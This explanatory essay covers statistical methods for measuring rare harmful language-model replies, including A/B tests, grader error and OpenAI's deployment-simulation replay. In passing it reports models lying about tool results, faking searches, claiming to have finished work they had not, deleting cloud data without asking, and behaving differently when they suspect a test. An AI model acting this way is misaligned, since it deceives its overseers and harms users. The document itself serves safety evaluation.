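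Some of it must also be sampling noise, which is greater for weekly rates than for the rate over a whole deployment. If the GPT-5 sample was 200,000 turns spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week would contain about one harmful self-harm reply, and a sample of a million turns would contain only about four a week. The comparison of medians therefore probably overstates real drift, but it is still a good reason not to attribute a typical before-and-after change to the model.

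A developer can assume that drift is at most K per 100,000 in either direction, just as it can assume a cap on the gap between the arms of a test. The effect on the later turns is then within K of −70 per 100,000. If nothing else launched with the new model, the old model's past weekly rates are a reasonable guide to K, after allowing for noise.

### What a simultaneous comparison removes

Running both models over the same dates removes drift that affects both arms equally. A holiday, a news event or a change to a shared system prompt then raises or lowers harm in both arms. The estimate applies to the weeks of the test. If the system prompt changed halfway through, the estimate averages the effects under the two prompts.

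Drift can again bias the comparison if the developer changes the split during the test, as in a gradual rollout. Suppose the models are equally safe and there are 100,000 turns each week. Harm falls from 150 per 100,000 turns in the first week to 50 in the second, while the tuned model's share of turns rises from 10% to 50%.

- The tuned arm has 15 + 25 = 40 harmful turns among 60,000, or 67 per 100,000.
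- The old arm has 135 + 25 = 160 harmful turns among 140,000, or 114 per 100,000.

The tuned model appears to prevent 48 harmful turns per 100,000, although it has no effect. Comparing the arms within each week and then averaging the differences gives the correct answer, zero. The same method works for recorded traits such as country.

Comparing the models simultaneously does not remove bias from users who choose their own arm, replies from the wrong model, or a filter applied to only one arm. It also does not correct for a grader that judges one model's replies more accurately than the other's.

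### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have treated every grade in the invented table as correct. Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful replies it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags.

**Equal errors in both arms.** Suppose the grader in the invented test detects 80% of harmful replies and has a false-positive rate of 20 per 100,000. We can recover the true rate with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model graders:

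true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

To correct the flagged counts, we subtract about 20 false positives per 100,000 turns from each arm and divide by 0.8, the share of harmful replies that are flagged. The tuned arm's rate changes from 50 to 30/0.8, or about 38 per 100,000, and the old arm's changes from 120 to 100/0.8 = 125. The difference grows from −70 to about −88. False positives add almost the same number to both arms, so they cancel out in the difference, while missed replies shrink the measured difference.

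Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, prove that if the grader's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly harmful, the estimated complier effect equals the true one multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Under this condition, a grader whose detection rate exceeds its false-positive rate can't reverse the sign of the effect. In the invented test, the estimate of −75 corresponds to a true complier effect of about −94.

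They also derive sharp bounds for an analyst who knows only that the error rates are equal and that the grader is better than chance. For the invented table, these bounds put the complier effect between about −16,000 and −75 per 100,000. The −16,000 bound requires a grader that detects only 0.5% of harmful replies. The −75 bound is the useful one because it shows that equal errors can make a benefit look smaller than it is, but not larger.

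Random errors in the log of which model replied push the complier estimate away from zero, because they make the complier share look too small. If 1% of the entries for each model were wrong, the estimate would be −77 instead of −75. Random errors in the recorded assignment shrink the estimated effect of assignment but leave the complier estimate unbiased.

A safety fine-tune changes how a model writes, so the grader's error rates may differ between the two models. The table below applies Jiang and Ding's formula for unequal errors to the two arms.

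| Grader (invented), false positives per 100,000 harmless replies | True rate, tuned arm | True rate, old arm | Difference | Odds factor needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50 | 120 | −70 | 2.4 |
| Detects 80% in both arms; 20 false positives | 37.5 | 125 | −87.5 | 3.3 |
| Detects 40% in the tuned arm, 80% in the old; 20 false positives | 75 | 125 | −50 | 1.7 |
| Detects 80% in both; 20 false positives in the tuned arm, 90 in the old | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

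If the grader catches only 40% of the tuned model's harmful replies, the true figures are 75 for the tuned model and 125 for the untuned one. The fine-tune still helps, but a smaller difference between the users in the two arms could now explain the result. The benefit would disappear only if the grader caught as few as 24% of the tuned model's harmful replies.

False positives are the greater danger. A gap of 70 per 100,000 (0.07 percentage points) between the two false-positive rates would account for the entire observed difference. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Pinterest's system for estimating each day how often users see content that breaks the rules. When 0.1% of content is harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flagged items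 false alarms.

Real graders can be far worse than the invented one. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tested a grader on 5,000 replies, of which people had labelled 146 harmful. It caught 70 of them and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 4,800 per 100,000 harmless replies. An educational or explanatory framing accounted for 63 of the 76 misses. A fine-tune that taught a model to present risky content this way could therefore lower the measured harm rate without lowering the true one.

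Grader error can also make the tuned model look more harmful than it is. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a safety method that made a model engage with a topic instead of flatly refusing, and argues that the grader sometimes flagged the new style even when the content was harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise warns that graders validated on one model's replies become less accurate on another's.

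Measuring harm before and after a model change requires using the same grader with the same instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing the grader's instructions moved one model's measured harm rate between 13.3% and 37.5%. A developer that rewrites the instructions between two measurements could therefore mistake a change in the grader for a change in the model. Even with the same instructions, the grader's errors can differ between the two models.

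Correcting the grades of two models with the grader's error rates on only one of them can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example that uses exam questions instead of harm. On biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, because the grader was much worse at judging the first model's answers. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

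When harm is rare, the developer can avoid much of this by having people read every flagged reply, of which the invented test has only 170. With the errors in the table's second row, reviewers would confirm 30 harmful turns in the tuned arm and 100 in the old one. If the reviewers were right, a difference in false positives between the arms could no longer mislead the developer. But even experts sometimes disagree, and clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict in only 71% to 77% of cases.

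Harmful replies that the grader misses are harder to find. In the same example, the tuned arm has between seven and eight of them among almost 100,000 unflagged turns, too few to find by reading a small random sample. The developer needs a collection of known harmful replies from each model to see how many the grader catches.

### How many turns a test needs

Suppose every grade is correct and two equal arms have harm rates r₀ and r₁. The number of turns per arm that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is about

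n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)².

The invented rate of 5 undesired replies about suicide per 100,000 messages is close to the self-harm rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5. To detect a fall from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000, the formula gives a sample size of 7.84 × 0.000075 / 0.000025², or about 940,000 turns per arm.

| Harm per 100,000, old and tuned | Fall | Turns needed per arm | Harmful turns expected in the old arm |
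|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 60 | Half | 39,000 | 47 |
| 5 and 2.5 | Half | 940,000 | 47 |
| 120 and 96 | One fifth | 290,000 | 350 |
| 5 and 4 | One fifth | 7.1 million | 350 |

The number of harmful turns needed depends only on the relative fall, so a developer can plan a test by estimating how long the old arm will take to produce 47 harmful turns, or 350 for a smaller improvement. The formula assumes that turns are independent, so a test that takes many turns from each user needs more harmful turns.

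False positives sharply increase these numbers. With the grader that detects 80% of harmful replies and has 20 false positives per 100,000, a fall from 5 to 2.5 harmful replies per 100,000 looks like a fall from 24 to 22. Detecting that takes about 9 million turns per arm. If people check the flagged replies, the measured fall is from 4 to 2, and 1.2 million turns per arm are enough. They would have to read about 540 replies across both arms, which is little work compared with collecting almost 16 million extra turns.

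### Cheaper ways to measure rare harm

ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so OpenAI could fill two arms of 940,000 turns within minutes. For a product of that size, the main obstacle is the cost of grading the turns.

Pinterest reduces this cost by grading risky content more often than the rest. A cheap classifier gives each item a risk score, and the system samples items in proportion to their views and that score. It then weights each sampled item to correct for the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues explain that the classifier's mistakes can make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

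Suppose a classifier marks 1% of 940,000 turns as risky, and these include 40 of the 47 harmful ones. The developer grades all the risky turns and a random tenth of the others, and counts each harmful turn found in that tenth ten times. This reduces the number of turns graded from 940,000 to about 102,000. But the variance of the estimate more than doubles, because the seven harmful turns outside the risky group now contribute much more noise. To restore the original precision, the developer has to sample from about 2.3 times as many turns, but still grades only about a quarter as many as before.

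Other methods need fewer generated replies to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies much more often. They then weight each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's, so a reply that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

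Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method generates many replies in parallel. At intervals it pauses, copies unfinished replies that seem likely to become harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so the estimate stays unbiased. For an event with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best versions needed roughly half as many samples as ordinary sampling. A version that relied only on the harm score of the unfinished text needed more samples than ordinary sampling. If the developer later widens the definition of harm, they can reuse these samples without bias, unlike samples from the steered model.

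Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. Both also inherit the grader's errors. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts and models that don't reason before answering.

The probability of a harmful reply to one prompt can change greatly with the prompt's wording, so it can't be used as the harm rate for a whole product. When Angell and colleagues reworded a question about spreading xenophobia, one model's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from 0.013 to 28,000 per 100,000. To estimate harm across a product, a developer would have to run these methods on prompts that represent what its users ask and how they word it.

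## Replaying real prompts through the other model

A developer's logs contain the real prompts its users sent, including those whose grades are missing from an A/B test, so it doesn't have to invent representative ones. If the old model answered a turn in the tuned arm, the developer can send the same message, with the conversation before it, to the tuned model and grade the new reply. In the vitamin A trial, by contrast, researchers couldn't go back and give the supplement to the children who had missed it, so the bounds had to allow for every possible outcome.

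This replay only approximates Y(1), the grade that the tuned model's reply would have received at the time. The model's output is partly random, so it could have given many different replies to that message. This randomness largely averages out over thousands of turns, but differences between the replay and the live product, such as a different system prompt or different search results, do not, so their size has to be measured.

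### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues based their forecasts of ChatGPT's harm rates on replay, using a method they call deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *prefix*), and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close to the live product as possible.
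3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and grade the replies. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade live replies with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

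For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests. They filed the first forecasts before the release and revised ones six weeks later, after making the replay more realistic but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Among categories of disallowed content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a fixed set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all tracked categories with changes that large, replay was right 84% of the time.

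The gap between the two methods is a little smaller than it looks, because three of the fixed test's six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, replay got 8 of 14 right and the fixed test got 9 of 14, so neither did much better than chance.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4.

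| Category (per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, live | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
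| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Forecasts generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the live rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. According to the paper, the method can't be expected at this scale to measure behaviour rarer than 0.5 per 100,000 messages.

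The replay's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the replay had predicted. Errors for disallowed content were much smaller. Across all three forecast releases, the largest error in the nine categories that OpenAI's fixed test also covers was a factor of 4. But eight of the eleven disallowed-content forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer trying to show that a new model is safe.

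The main preregistered hypothesis was that replay would forecast the new model's misbehavior rates more accurately than assuming they would equal the last model's. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues explain that the simple forecast was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories. Replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also beat rates estimated from the fixed test (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the results.

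### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This replay uses the prompts GPT-5.4 received in live use, so any difference from the live rate beyond sampling noise comes from the replay environment. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to prompts from GPT-5.2's users, which isolates the effect of the prompts.

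The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software in the live product, which they have since fixed.

A developer who wants to fill in the missing grades of an A/B test replays the very turns that lack a grade, so a shift in what people ask can't distort the results. The environment still can, and it was the source of the 21-fold error.

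The developer can measure the environment's effect in the same way. In the invented test, the tuned model answered 95,000 turns in its own arm and gave 38 harmful replies. Suppose the developer replays those turns through the tuned model and gets 19 harmful replies. Replay then understates harm by a factor of about 2, or between 1.2 and 3.5 allowing for chance, and the developer can scale up its other replays by that factor. Because the factor is an average, it could be too small for the missing turns if they rely on tools more than the others do.

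### Prompts from a public dataset

Outsiders can't see a developer's logs, so the researchers tried WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The forecasts had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, but they still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate.

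Errors were largest for the six categories of behaviour tied to long tasks and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. They were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

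An outsider could therefore use WildChat to check roughly whether a fine-tune made a model safer in ordinary chat, but not to fill in the missing grades of an A/B test. Those grades belong to turns that a safety rule, a contract or an outage singled out, and a random sample of old public chats won't resemble those turns.

### Narrowing the bounds

Suppose again that assignment in the invented test was random and affected harm only through the served model. Without replay, the population effect can only be bounded between −2,072 and +4,928 per 100,000, because we have no grades for the tuned model on 5,000 turns or for the old model on 2,000.

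Even a small replay removes most of that width. Suppose the developer replays 300 randomly chosen turns from one set and finds no harmful replies. If the true rate were 1% or more, this would happen at most about one time in twenty. Capping the rate at 1% in both sets allows at most 50 harmful replies on the 5,000 turns and 20 on the 2,000.

- If the tuned model answered every turn, it would harm between 38 and 88 per 100,000.
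- If the old model answered every turn, it would harm between 110 and 130.
- The population effect is therefore between 38 − 130 = −92 and 88 − 110 = −22.

The interval has narrowed from 7,000 to 70 per 100,000 and now excludes zero. The cap on the 2,000 turns affects only the lower end, so the developer can skip replaying those turns and still conclude that the fine-tune reduces harm. The tuned model's rate on the 5,000 turns has to stay below 1.44%, the earlier limit of 72 harmful replies.

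Suppose the developer replays all 5,000 turns and finds five harmful replies, or 0.1%. The next table shows how far off that figure could be. Its last column gives the odds factor that would overturn the conclusion if assignment were not random.

| True rate compared with the replayed 0.1% (invented data, per 100,000) | Tuned model's harm rate over all turns | Upper bound on the population effect | Odds factor that would undo the conclusion |
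|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 43 | −67 | 2.56 |
| 5 times as high | 63 | −47 | 1.75 |
| 10 times as high | 88 | −22 | 1.25 |
| 14.4 times as high | 110 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 21 times as high | 143 | +33 | Already undone |

The conclusion holds even with a five-fold error, which is enough to cover the errors in nearly all of OpenAI's forecasts, including every one in the nine categories of disallowed content. It fails if the error is as large as the one for calculator hacking. Allowing for error in the replay also leaves less room for departures from random assignment. A developer who allows for a five-fold error can tolerate an odds factor of only 1.75, which corresponds to c = 0.136 with equal arms.

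Chance reduces the margin further. The five harmful replies could easily have been two or ten, and the counts of 38 and 110 harmful turns from the live test are uncertain too. After allowing for this uncertainty, the conclusion holds for errors of up to about six-fold instead of 14.4-fold. The developer can recover some of the margin by replaying each turn several times, which averages out the randomness in the model's replies.

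A launch decision is slightly easier to support, because it compares the tuned model with the old arm's 120 harmful turns per 100,000. At the replayed rate of 0.1%, the tuned model would produce 43 per 100,000 if it answered everything, a change of −77. If the true rate were five times the replayed rate, the change would be −57. Harmful turns would increase only if the true rate were more than about 16 times the replayed rate.

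Replay looks so strong here because it supplies only 5% of the turns in the tuned model's arm, while the model's live replies cover the other 95%. Suppose the developer had skipped the live test, replayed everything, and estimated 50 harmful turns per 100,000 for the tuned model and 120 for the old one. If replay understated the tuned model's rate by a factor of 2.4 and got the old model's right, both true rates would be 120 and the fine-tune would have no effect. Errors that change both rates by the same factor would cancel out in the ratio, but a fine-tune that changes how a model uses its tools may well make the errors differ between the two models.

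### Turns that the developer can't replay

A developer that excludes the same kinds of conversation as Williams and colleagues did can't replay some of the missing turns. For example, a contract that keeps a business customer on the old version probably also restricts what the developer may do with that customer's messages.

A few such turns are enough to bring back the worst case. Suppose the developer can replay only 4,000 of the 5,000 turns and finds four harmful replies. The other 1,000 could all be harmful, so the upper bound is 38 + 4 + 1,000 − 110 = +932 per 100,000. To keep the conclusion, the developer has to argue that the tuned model would reply harmfully to fewer than 6.8% of those 1,000 turns. That is a modest claim for most business traffic, but it is a judgement that the replay doesn't test.

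The replay must also measure the same thing as the live test. If the live product has an output filter and the replay leaves it out, the replayed rate will be too high. The replays in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) tested the model without the other safety layers, so the company expected live rates to be lower than its estimates. For harassment, the estimate was about 56 potentially violating replies per 100,000 turns. The card also reports that replayed and live rates for GPT-5.4 sometimes differed substantially on the same conversations.

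### Tools that depend on the outside world

Suppose a user asks a model to clean up a folder of code. To replay that request faithfully, the developer needs the folder as it was that day. The developer also can't run an untested model on the real folder, because the model might delete something, and the test is meant to prevent such harm.

OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with a second language model. When the model under test issues a command, the simulator writes the output that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues tried this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed another model the real and replayed endings of a session and asked which was real. With a bare simulator, the judge mistook the replay for the real session 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original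 session, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool outputs, and read-only versions of network services. Because the judge was a language model, the test shows only that such a model can't find the differences, not that there are none.

Later in 2026, OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Both models answered every task, so the comparison has no noncompliance and no self-selection. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. The rates were 63 and 135 per 100,000 tasks, a difference of −72 with a margin of error of at most about ±37 if the tasks are independent. The company describes the result as a signal about its internal use, because outside customers set different tasks.

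This replay was less convincing in one respect, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. In the earlier ChatGPT study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the traditional test tasks. In the coding replays, however, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which several models had produced. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after excluding tasks where either model mentioned such a suspicion, but this check can't detect suspicions that a model leaves out of its reasoning.

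### Users who react

Replay changes one reply and stops. In a live test, the user reads the reply and may rephrase the question, carry on or leave.

In an invented example, 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations open with a risky request. The old model answers 5% of these harmfully, which makes 50 harmful conversations. The tuned model answers 1% harmfully, which makes 10, and refuses the other 990. A replay of the opening messages would show a reduction of 40 per 100,000. But if half of the refused users rephrase their request and the tuned model answers 4% of them harmfully, that adds about 20 harmful conversations. A live test that graded whole conversations would then show a reduction of only about 20. The replay misses the rephrased requests because they are not in the old model's logs, since its users seldom had a reason to write them.

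Replay can also overstate the harm the tuned model would cause. Its first reply might have calmed a user down or led them to leave, but the log still contains the later messages that user sent to the old model. If so, replaying those messages counts harm from exchanges that would never have taken place with the tuned model.

Earlier replies cause a related problem. When the developer replays the tenth message of a conversation, the old model has written the previous nine replies. If those replies had already complied with half of a dangerous request, the tuned model starts from a situation it might not have created. Replay then measures the effect of changing the model for one turn, but a developer who plans to retire the old model wants to know the effect of having the tuned model write every reply.

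In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Their breakdown of the errors is consistent with this. GPT-5.2's users had reacted to that model's earlier replies rather than GPT-5.4's, but replacing one set of prompts with the other changed GPT-5.4's measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. In the invented test, an error of that size on the 5,000 replayed turns would be harmless.

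But successive releases of the same product respond to users in much the same way. A fine-tune that makes a model refuse far more often could change what people write next more than switching between those releases does. The finding also concerns how often a single reply is harmful, so it provides little evidence about harm that builds up over weeks, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI lists longer simulations as a possible way to make replay more faithful.

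One alternative is to simulate the user as well. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI tests its models in long conversations with a simulated user who responds to what the model writes, and grades every reply instead of only the last. This can expose failures that appear only after many turns. It can't supply the missing grades, because the simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the share of them who receive a harmful reply is not an estimate of the share of real users who would.

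A live test records how real people respond to a model, but only after they are assigned to it. In the invented test, the developer could compare whole conversations between the arms to see whether users of the tuned model rephrase more often and eventually get a harmful answer. If they do, replaying single turns will understate the tuned model's harm on the 5,000 turns as well, and the developer should allow for a larger error there.
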